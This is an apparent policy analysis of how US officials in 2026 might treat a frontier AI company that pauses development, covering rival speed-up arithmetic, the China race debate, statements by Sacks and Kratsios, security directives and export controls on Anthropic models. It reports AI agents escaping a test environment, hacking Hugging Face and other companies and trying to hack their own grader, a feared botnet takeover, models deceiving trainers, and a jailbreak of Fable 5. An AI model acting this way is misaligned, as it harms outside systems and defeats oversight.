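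Support that starts late shortens the delay much less. If it starts in month 9, the rival has 6 of its 15 months of work left. A 25 percent speed-up cuts those 6 months to 4.8, so the rival arrives in month 13.8 and a delay of 1.8 months remains. For support that starts in month *t*, the threshold rises to *g* / (*L* − *t*). In month 9 that is 3 / 3, or 100 percent, so the government would have to double the rival's speed. From month 12 onward, no amount of support could cancel the delay.

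| Support for the rival | Rival arrives in month | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 3.0 months' delay |
| 10% faster from the start | 13.6 | 1.6 months' delay |
| 25% faster from the start | 12.0 | No delay |
| 40% faster from the start | 10.7 | 1.3 months sooner |
| 25% faster from month 9 | 13.8 | 1.8 months' delay |
| 100% faster from month 9 | 12.0 | No delay |

The pessimistic view is right only if rivals would receive support that is both large and quick. The government can move some of its business quickly. A defense official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But using a rival's finished model doesn't necessarily help the rival build its next one faster.

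The model leaves out other effects of the pause on the rival. Customers and engineers who leave the paused company might speed the rival up. If they made it 10 percent faster, the government would only need to add about 14 percent to cancel the delay, because 1.1 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25. But if the rival had been learning from the paused company, and losing that source of ideas made it 10 percent slower, the government would have to add about 39 percent, because 0.9 × 1.39 ≈ 1.25.

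There is some evidence that developers learn from each other in this way. Arbel and Tokson point to o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and that did better by working through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1. A leader that paused would no longer give its rivals this kind of information, an argument for pausing that pessimists tend to miss.

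The model also shows a weakness in Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead: officials could end the pause by speeding up a rival, without contacting Anthropic. With a 3-month lead, Anthropic could pause for up to 3 months before losing the lead entirely. If officials made the rival 10 percent faster, Anthropic could pause for only 1.6 months. If they made the rival 25 percent faster, Anthropic would have no lead, and the commitment would lapse almost as soon as it took effect.

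### How close the rivals are

The model's result depends heavily on the gap, which seems to be small among American developers. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026 that the labs were changing places on the leaderboards every month, and Amodei's "nearly as fast" also suggests a small gap. If the closest American rival is one month behind, a lone pause delays the capability by at most one month. A speed-up of 1/12, or about 8 percent, would then cancel the delay. This case is the most favorable to the pessimistic view because officials would not have to do much.

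Companies that trade places on a leaderboard aren't necessarily equally close to a new and dangerous capability. A company may also have a much better model that it hasn't released, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Estimates of China's lag vary more. Sacks put it at six to nine months, and officials cited six months in August. A Politico report from June, quoted by Currier (2026), gave the United States at most six to twelve months before Beijing could compete with the newest models. Test scores suggest a smaller gap. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026. The percentage is not very informative, because it depends on where the scale starts. If these are chess-style ratings, a 39-point lead means that the American model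 would win about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons.

New Chinese models have sustained the argument. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley by matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at tasks that require a series of actions. Anthropic had stronger models by then, but the administration was still debating how they should be released. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and presented it as competitive with leading Western systems on some measures, though a joint American and British evaluation found that it still lagged in important respects. All these figures date from the spring and summer of 2026, and such estimates go out of date within months.

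China's distance behind the American leader matters less when only one company pauses than officials' remarks suggest. Suppose, in the same example, that the best Chinese company is six to nine months behind the leader and would reach the capability between months 18 and 21. If the leader pauses, its American rival still gets there in month 15, so the American lead shrinks to between three and six months without government help. If every American company paused for six months, the first would get there in month 18 and the lead could disappear. Losing the lead to China is therefore a much stronger objection to a slowdown across the American industry than to a pause by one company.

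That could change if Chinese developers caught up further. If the Chinese gap narrowed to three months, the American rival and its Chinese competitor would both arrive in month 15. Officials would then have a stronger reason to speed up the rival, because a pause by one company alone would end the country's lead.

### China's response to calls for a slowdown

The Chinese government has shown no sign of slowing down to match an American pause. On July 17, 2026, at an AI conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body whose 29 founding members include Russia but no major Western democracy. Xi also urged countries to take the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Hajdari describes this as an alternative to the Western effort to pace development.

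China has cooperated with other countries on some AI safety efforts. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on AI safety, and it has held safety talks with the United States. It also requires AI models to pass government reviews of their safety and content before release, although the rules do not cover later changes. But industry observers say many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability instead.

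Kahn writes, citing Bloomberg News, that by September Beijing also wanted the United States to show, before serious negotiations began, that American AI companies faced comparable requirements on safety, disclosure and auditing. An account affiliated with Chinese state media accused Washington of using AI safety rules to hold back China's rise, and criticized Anthropic's Claude in particular.

A voluntary pause would probably not meet Beijing's conditions, which concern what the American government requires of its companies. Washington was also moving away from such requirements, and at a G20 technology meeting that same week it was reportedly asking other countries to support principles that discouraged new AI regulators. Chinese officials could easily regard a pause at Anthropic as one company's private decision, or as a trick. American officials could then cite China's lack of response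 as a reason to help Anthropic's competitors.

### Critics of the race story

Some researchers deny that the United States and China are in this kind of race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the argument in the most detail, drawing on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Ó hÉigeartaigh uses the term "dangerous fiction" for the idea of a race toward decisive strategic advantage, in which whoever builds the most powerful AI first dominates everyone else.

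According to the article, Chinese policy does not fit American policymakers' common assumption that China is racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and is mostly about spreading AI through industry to help the economy and deal with an aging population. The government has not gathered the country's computing power for one big project, as a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu, one of those that do talk about AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

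Other specialists agree about China's priorities. Brookings describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack the chips and capital of American firms, four of which planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission on China that it would be a mistake to assume that the Chinese share America's fixation on the leading edge (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin, interviewed by Lindsay on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, called the belief that China would win if America slowed down "complete BS" (*The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*).

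This is good evidence that the Chinese government is not organizing a sprint to AGI, but weaker evidence that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Chinese companies could catch up by making cheaper models and copying what works, even if they aren't trying to overtake anyone. Lohn himself notes that Chinese firms have already taken the lead in open models from American firms, and that the low prices of those models are undercutting American AI services.

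Arbel and Tokson question what winning would mean. The space race had a clear goal, landing on the Moon, but competition in AI has no obvious end. New ideas also spread quickly, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its competitors too. Arbel and Tokson consider one possible exception, in which an AI improves itself so fast that the first company to build it can never be caught. They doubt this would happen, because returns usually diminish and developers would still need chips and electricity. They also admit that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have given countries leads that lasted for decades. Those leads depended on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than software.

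The critics also argue that AI companies benefit from claiming that the US is in a race with China. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. The opponents had funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In its recommendations for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for measures ranging from faster data-center construction to looser copyright rules.

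These criticisms are mostly about whether officials should believe in a race, but the fact that many already do matters more for predicting how they would respond to a pause. If anything, the evidence of lobbying strengthens the pessimistic view. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. A company that wanted its paused rival's contracts could use the same method, and the pause would give it an unusually good example to cite.

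Arbel and Tokson warn that a false belief in a race can create one, because each country may take the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and respond by investing more. If American officials moved support from a company that paused to its rivals, they would give Beijing another such sign. They would also show other American developers that pausing is likely to lose them the government's support.

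Anthropic would have particular difficulty here because it helped spread the fear of China. Amodei has warned for years that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, usually to argue for tighter chip controls. If Anthropic paused, officials could cite those warnings against the decision, and he would have to persuade them that the danger inside his own company was greater than the danger from China.

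## The view that the government would leave the company to its choice

If officials treated a pause as the company's own business, they would not have to compare those dangers. Two people who shaped Trump's AI policy took roughly this view in September 2026. On September 13, Sacks wrote on X that he supported a company's decision to slow down if its unreleased models scared it enough. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he added, as Garekar reports.

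A week later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the same point on Fox News Sunday. According to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the interview, he said that a company that really believed it was building something unsafe could stop without anyone forcing it to. His statement carries more weight as a guide to policy than Sacks's, because he presented it as the administration's position and Sacks had by then moved to an advisory role as co-chair of the president's science and technology council.

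If both men meant what they said, a company that paused would keep its contracts and permits, but officials would not compensate it for lost sales, press its competitors to pause too, or endorse its warning. In the earlier example, the pause would keep its full three-month benefit.

Rivals could still gain, even if no official wanted to punish the paused company. An agency that buys the best model available might choose a competitor's once the company had nothing new to offer.

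### Why the view fits a light-touch policy

Sacks has argued for years for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build and sell new technology without asking the government first. He wrote in July that this was how America "won the internet", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). By the same reasoning, a company presumably wouldn't need permission to stop building a model. Sacks also objected when the government held models back, warning in June that restricting access to the most advanced American models risked undercutting Trump's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

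Even officials who see AI as a race with China might leave the company to its choice, since a pause by one company threatens the American lead much less than an industry-wide slowdown would. An official who worries mainly about China may not care much which American company is in front.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted to discourage recklessness through product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a faulty product causes, rather than by having officials approve models before release. Sacks told the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that they should stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic.

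He meant this as a criticism, but if he is right about liability, a pause becomes more believable. A sincere company expects lawsuits that it can avoid by stopping, while a bluffing company thinks its model is harmless and expects none. An official could therefore doubt the company's altruism and still conclude that it was worried. In the signaling condition, liability lowers *C*ₛ, the sincere company's cost of stopping, and leaves *C*ᵢ, the bluffer's cost, about the same.

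This depends on a credible threat of lawsuits. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to treating liability as a reason not to regulate them. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban's reply to Sacks, which pointed out that someone would first have to pass new laws for AI or work out how existing laws apply. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because the damage might exceed what a developer could pay and the lawsuits would come afterwards.

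In remarks quoted in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Kratsios wanted to spare AI innovators "undue regulatory burdens" but said that complete deregulation would not deliver AI's full benefits, since wide adoption depends on public trust. In the September interview, he added that the government had enough tools to deal with problems of this kind and had used them before. A company should therefore not take "just stop" as a promise that officials would never intervene.

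### The September call for a slowdown

Sacks and Kratsios were responding to a campaign for a slowdown. In its best-known proposal, a September 12 essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask any company to stop, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

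He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm also tried to hack the system that graded its performance.

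The attack did little damage. Amodei worried that a more capable but no better aligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
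2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support to be legal.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step by itself, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

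Amodei also thought a slowdown made sense now, though it had not in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He said models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. With current models to study, he thought even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

Days before the essay appeared, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared and said OpenAI would match his commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call,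 and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

Trump responded the next day in Ireland. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he considered the warnings exaggerated.

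On September 14, Trump called the whole thing "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. He also claimed that the industry was already regulated and that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Sacks was similarly dismissive in an interview, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

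Trump and Sacks distrusted the executives for different reasons. Sacks thought the leading companies wanted rules that would hobble newer competitors. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules are unlikely to both hobble newcomers and bankrupt the leaders. Amodei had already answered Sacks's charge in August, after Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He said Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", Fortune (2026) reported.

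*Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) reports that on September 19 Trump promised not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He said he would instead "cherish it, help it, and watch over it", leaving bad behavior to the existing courts and a new "AI Force". This promise is less neutral than the one Kratsios made the next day. A president who wants to help an industry grow has no obvious reason to interfere with a company that pauses, but he might well do more to help its rivals that continue.

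The dismissive tone did not last long. Kratsios said in his interview that talks with China about avoiding shared risks could be productive, which was close to part of Amodei's third step. On October 3, International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Bessent had criticized "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. By then the White House had issued an accord that recommended embedded evaluators across the industry. If officials' views could change this much in two weeks, "just stop" is probably a poor guide to how they would treat a six-month pause.

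### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work that summer, after the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had broken out of a controlled test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached systems that Hugging Face used to run its business. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's response on August 18.

The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. According to Greenberg's *OpenAI Pauses AI Training Following Security Breaches*, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models while it improved its safeguards. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI also temporarily slowed its scaling. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had stronger security and alignment controls.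 OpenAI was also cautious because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own safety policy.

The delay to the run is closer to a safety pause than the two-week stop is, because it held up OpenAI's most ambitious training and continued after the rest of the pause ended. But OpenAI carried on with other training and kept selling its existing products.

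The best clue to how the government reacted comes from a critic, Marcus, who remarked on September 17 that the Trump administration had not done anything about OpenAI's string of security incidents. This fits a government that leaves companies alone, and the inaction is striking because OpenAI's agents had attacked another American company. But Marcus was complaining that nobody had held OpenAI responsible for the break-ins, so his remark does not show whether any agency moved contracts or other support to OpenAI's competitors during the pause.

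Officials would have had little reason to move anything. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work, it would have lost two weeks, about a twelfth of the six-month lead over China that officials were citing in August. The pause also followed an embarrassing accident that anyone could understand, so officials did not have to take the company's word for a danger they could not see. They might react very differently to a company that stopped for six months because of something its researchers had found inside a model.

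### How much the officials' words are worth

An official gives up almost nothing by telling companies they may stop, as long as none of them stops for long. The conservative writer Bolt (2026) presents the remark as a dare in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Someone who thinks the companies are bluffing does not expect to have to decide how to respond if one actually stops.

The remark was also politically useful. Midterm elections were less than seven weeks away, and more than half of respondents in a Pew survey published in August were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By telling companies to stop if they were afraid, officials could put the responsibility on the industry without adopting a policy of their own.

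A rough calculation shows how little such a remark should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that officials would leave a paused company alone or that they would help its rivals. Officials who would leave it alone are very likely to say that it is free to stop, say with a 90 percent chance. Officials who would later help its rivals might say so too, perhaps with a 60 percent chance, since the words are free and make the company look insincere. Having heard the remark, the observer should put the chance that officials would leave the company alone at

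0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

which is only a little above the 50 percent they started with. Now suppose instead that a company had stopped for six months and the government had done nothing. If officials inclined to help rivals would hold back for that long only 20 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 82 percent. The numbers are invented, but observed behavior would be much better evidence than anything Sacks or Kratsios said on X or on television.

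Their words may still have some effect. If officials later punished a company for stopping, the company could quote Kratsios in response. This would embarrass the White House but would not bind the agencies that award contracts.

### One company or the whole industry

Most of what Trump said that September was about slowing the whole industry, so it is weaker evidence about a pause by one company than the heated argument suggests. The requests being made at the time required quite different things from Washington, and Republicans responded to them differently.

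| Request | What Washington would have to do | Republican response in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Nothing | Sacks and Kratsios said it was free to |
| Companies agree to slow down | Waive antitrust law | Senator Josh Hawley called it a "reward" and wanted liability instead |
| All frontier developers must slow down | Impose and enforce rules | Trump and Sacks rejected it |
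| The United States and China cooperate | Negotiate and verify | Kratsios was open to talks on shared risks |

A lone pause requires less of the government than the other options, and it is the only one that both Sacks and Kratsios explicitly accepted. Their acceptance is the best evidence for the hands-off view. It also means that a company could lose their goodwill by demanding that its competitors stop too.

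The companies had reasons for not taking up the offer. When lab employees published their letter in July, critics quickly said that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, and The AI Daily Brief thought the criticism had merit. Anthropic had already argued in June against pausing alone, partly because it thought one lab stopping would not create the broader deliberation the moment required, Quartz (2026) reported.

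Sacks and Amodei disagree about where the danger lies. Sacks treats an unsafe model like an unsafe car, whose manufacturer can remove the danger by not selling it. Amodei is worried about what the whole industry is building. If Anthropic stopped, its own models could not form the swarm he fears, but a competitor's could, and Anthropic's customers would be just as exposed to the attack. Sacks's advice works when the danger comes from one company's model, but does little when it comes from the whole industry. Most of the incidents that year fell between the two, since each involved a particular company's model but several companies had incidents.

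In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, much as he had in January. But he also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Sacks and Kratsios also described a company that has lost confidence in its own product, but Amodei's condition for stopping is much stricter. They spoke of a company that found its current work unsafe, while he would stop if he came to think that safe AI was impossible. On his account, a company could find a particular model alarming and still have good reason to fix it and carry on.

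### If the halted company supplied the military

Defense Department officials would have more to lose from a pause than Sacks or Kratsios, because their department depends on AI models and neither man runs one that does. Ma points out that while Trump was promising not to hinder the industry, other parts of his administration had been trying to rein it in. The Commerce Department had temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

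Both measures concerned models that Anthropic had already built, so they provide little direct evidence of how the government would treat a company that declines to build the next one. They do suggest that this administration respects a developer's decisions only until an agency thinks its own mission is at risk.

A pause leaves existing models in use, so military officials would not care right away. They would start to care when the company missed the date by which they had expected a better model, or sooner if their contract promised regular upgrades. They would care at once if the company decided that its current models were also dangerous and withdrew them.

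The Pentagon has several AI suppliers, so it has less need to press the one that stopped, but it can more easily give the next order to another. The White House could therefore leave the company alone while the Pentagon took its business to a rival, in which case the optimists and pessimists would both be partly right. The money alone would probably not speed up the rival much, because the Pentagon's awards to AI developers have been small.

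The government would be least likely to stay indifferent if the military had built the paused company's model into a system and could not quickly switch that system to another supplier. Officials would then want guarantees that the company would keep maintaining the model, and might press it to resume work on a replacement.

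## The view that security officials would welcome a pause

Other security officials might welcome a pause. People who defend government networks or track foreign spies worry about what a powerful model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. In June 2026, Trump gave some of them a formal role in examining new models. If they believed the company's warning, they could defend it to colleagues who worried only about falling behind.

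Officials quickly took one developer's warning seriously that year. But they mostly wanted early access for the government and fewer users elsewhere, both of which a company can provide without pausing.

### Why security officials might want a halt

A model that attacks other systems by itself can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, so delaying the release isn't enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic later confirmed that its models had hacked other companies three times, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Klare names rogue behavior by advanced models as one reason the administration rethought its hands-off policy. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, had already said in February that the politics were shifting his group's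 way, "mostly because the capabilities are increasing".

Foreign spies could also steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run the model without its maker's safeguards. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, warned that Beijing was racing to "build and acquire" abilities like those of Mythos. Spies can't steal a model that a company hasn't trained, so this worry could support a pause. But Sulmeyer also thought China might be closer to building its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped, and an American pause would do little about that.

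The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to guard models against theft and distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The officials' help could include threat intelligence and staff vetting. Trump did not ask companies to wait for stronger defenses, though an official might prefer that if they agreed with the RAND researchers that companies could not yet stop the most capable state hackers.

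The armed forces have their own reason to avoid a model that its maker can't control. In the same memorandum, Trump required security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behavior toward given objectives. If a developer paused because it could neither control nor steer its next model, it would be withholding a model that the Pentagon could not properly use anyway.

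The remaining reason is that defenders need time to repair software before attackers gain the same AI abilities. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement that it was withholding Mythos Preview, makes this case. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, and warned that defending the world's software might take years while AI would improve substantially within months.

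This is a good argument for withholding a finished model, but a poor one for not building it, because defenders need the model to find the flaws. Suppose attackers will have an equally capable model in *T* months, and the new model lets defenders repair flaws *r* times as fast as their old tools do. With restricted access to the new model, defenders complete *rT* months' worth of repairs at the old rate before attackers catch up. If the company pauses instead, and this delays the attackers by *d* months, defenders complete *T* + *d*. The pause is better only if

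*d* > (*r* − 1)*T*

If *T* is 6 months and *r* is 5, the pause would have to delay attackers by more than two years. These numbers are invented. A pause looks better if the new model adds little to what defenders already have, or if attackers mostly get their models by copying American ones.

### How Washington responded to Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The Treasury held its urgent meeting with bank chiefs on April 7, the day of the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that some people familiar with the matter took Powell's presence as a sign of concern for the whole financial system rather than of another round in the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

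That Friday Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that the government was taking every step it could to keep people safe. He counted Anthropic's agreement to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out" as one of those steps. This is probably the best evidence that officials can welcome a company's restraint, although Hassett was talking about a release and not about training.

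On April 17, Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Pentagon was still trying to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quotes one official as saying that "every agency except" the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. It also quotes a less friendly official, who complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government" and that the approach was working.

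Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, already had the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department was using Anthropic's newest model while arguing in court that the company's tools endangered national security.

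The warning improved Anthropic's standing in parts of the government. But Mythos attracted officials as well as alarming them, and a company that had stopped before building it would have had much less to offer.

Officials' wish to use Mythos also affected who else could have it. At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access, for a total of around 120. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the opposition to security concerns and to a reported fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without hindering the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By June 2, Anthropic had added another 150 organizations.

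Anthropic's caution may have put it at a disadvantage for a while. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI was also limiting access to trusted partners, though less tightly. Yet *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the government examined the expansion of OpenAI's program less closely. A company that raises an alarm can draw scrutiny that a quieter rival avoids, which would help the rival even if no official intended that.

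### Testing agreements and the June directives

On May 5, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model can do when nothing blocks its answers, which they would need to know to check a company's reason for pausing.

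Government agencies disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility too. Kahn notes that CAISI's staff don't necessarily have access to the classified information or the hacking expertise available elsewhere in government. Hassett suggested that the administration might license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Wiles publicly rebuked him, saying that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

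After cancelling an earlier version in May, Trump settled some of this on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

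A company thinking about a pause could use this process, because Trump allowed developers to ask about models still "under development". If the company feared its model's hacking ability, it could show the unfinished model to the NSA and perhaps get a powerful agency to back up its concern. But the classified test is for hacking, so it would do little to help a company that suspected its model of deceiving its trainers.

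Sympathetic officials could not use the order to make rivals stop too. Trump wrote that it does not authorize any mandatory license or permit "for the development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for that language, and that Sacks also secured the 30-day limit and kept the process voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory.

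Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

The security memorandum came three days after the order, and Klare reads it as part of a more cautious approach. The Electronic Privacy Information Center took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both readings have some support, because Trump demanded rigorous testing of military AI but also told agencies to make the most advanced models available to security staff "without delay".

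The memorandum would make some pauses riskier than others. Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them to cancel contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with his policy. A developer that stopped training but kept supplying its existing models would probably be safe from cancellation. If it repeatedly withdrew models already in military use, officials could cite the memorandum to cancel its contracts.

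### The export restriction

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. On June 12, a letter from Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model without a license. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

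Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

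*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied these grounds to all foreigners everywhere.

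The order's legal basis is doubtful. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud did not count as exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or source code. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model by distillation, so access amounts to handing over the technology. But the department's own rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

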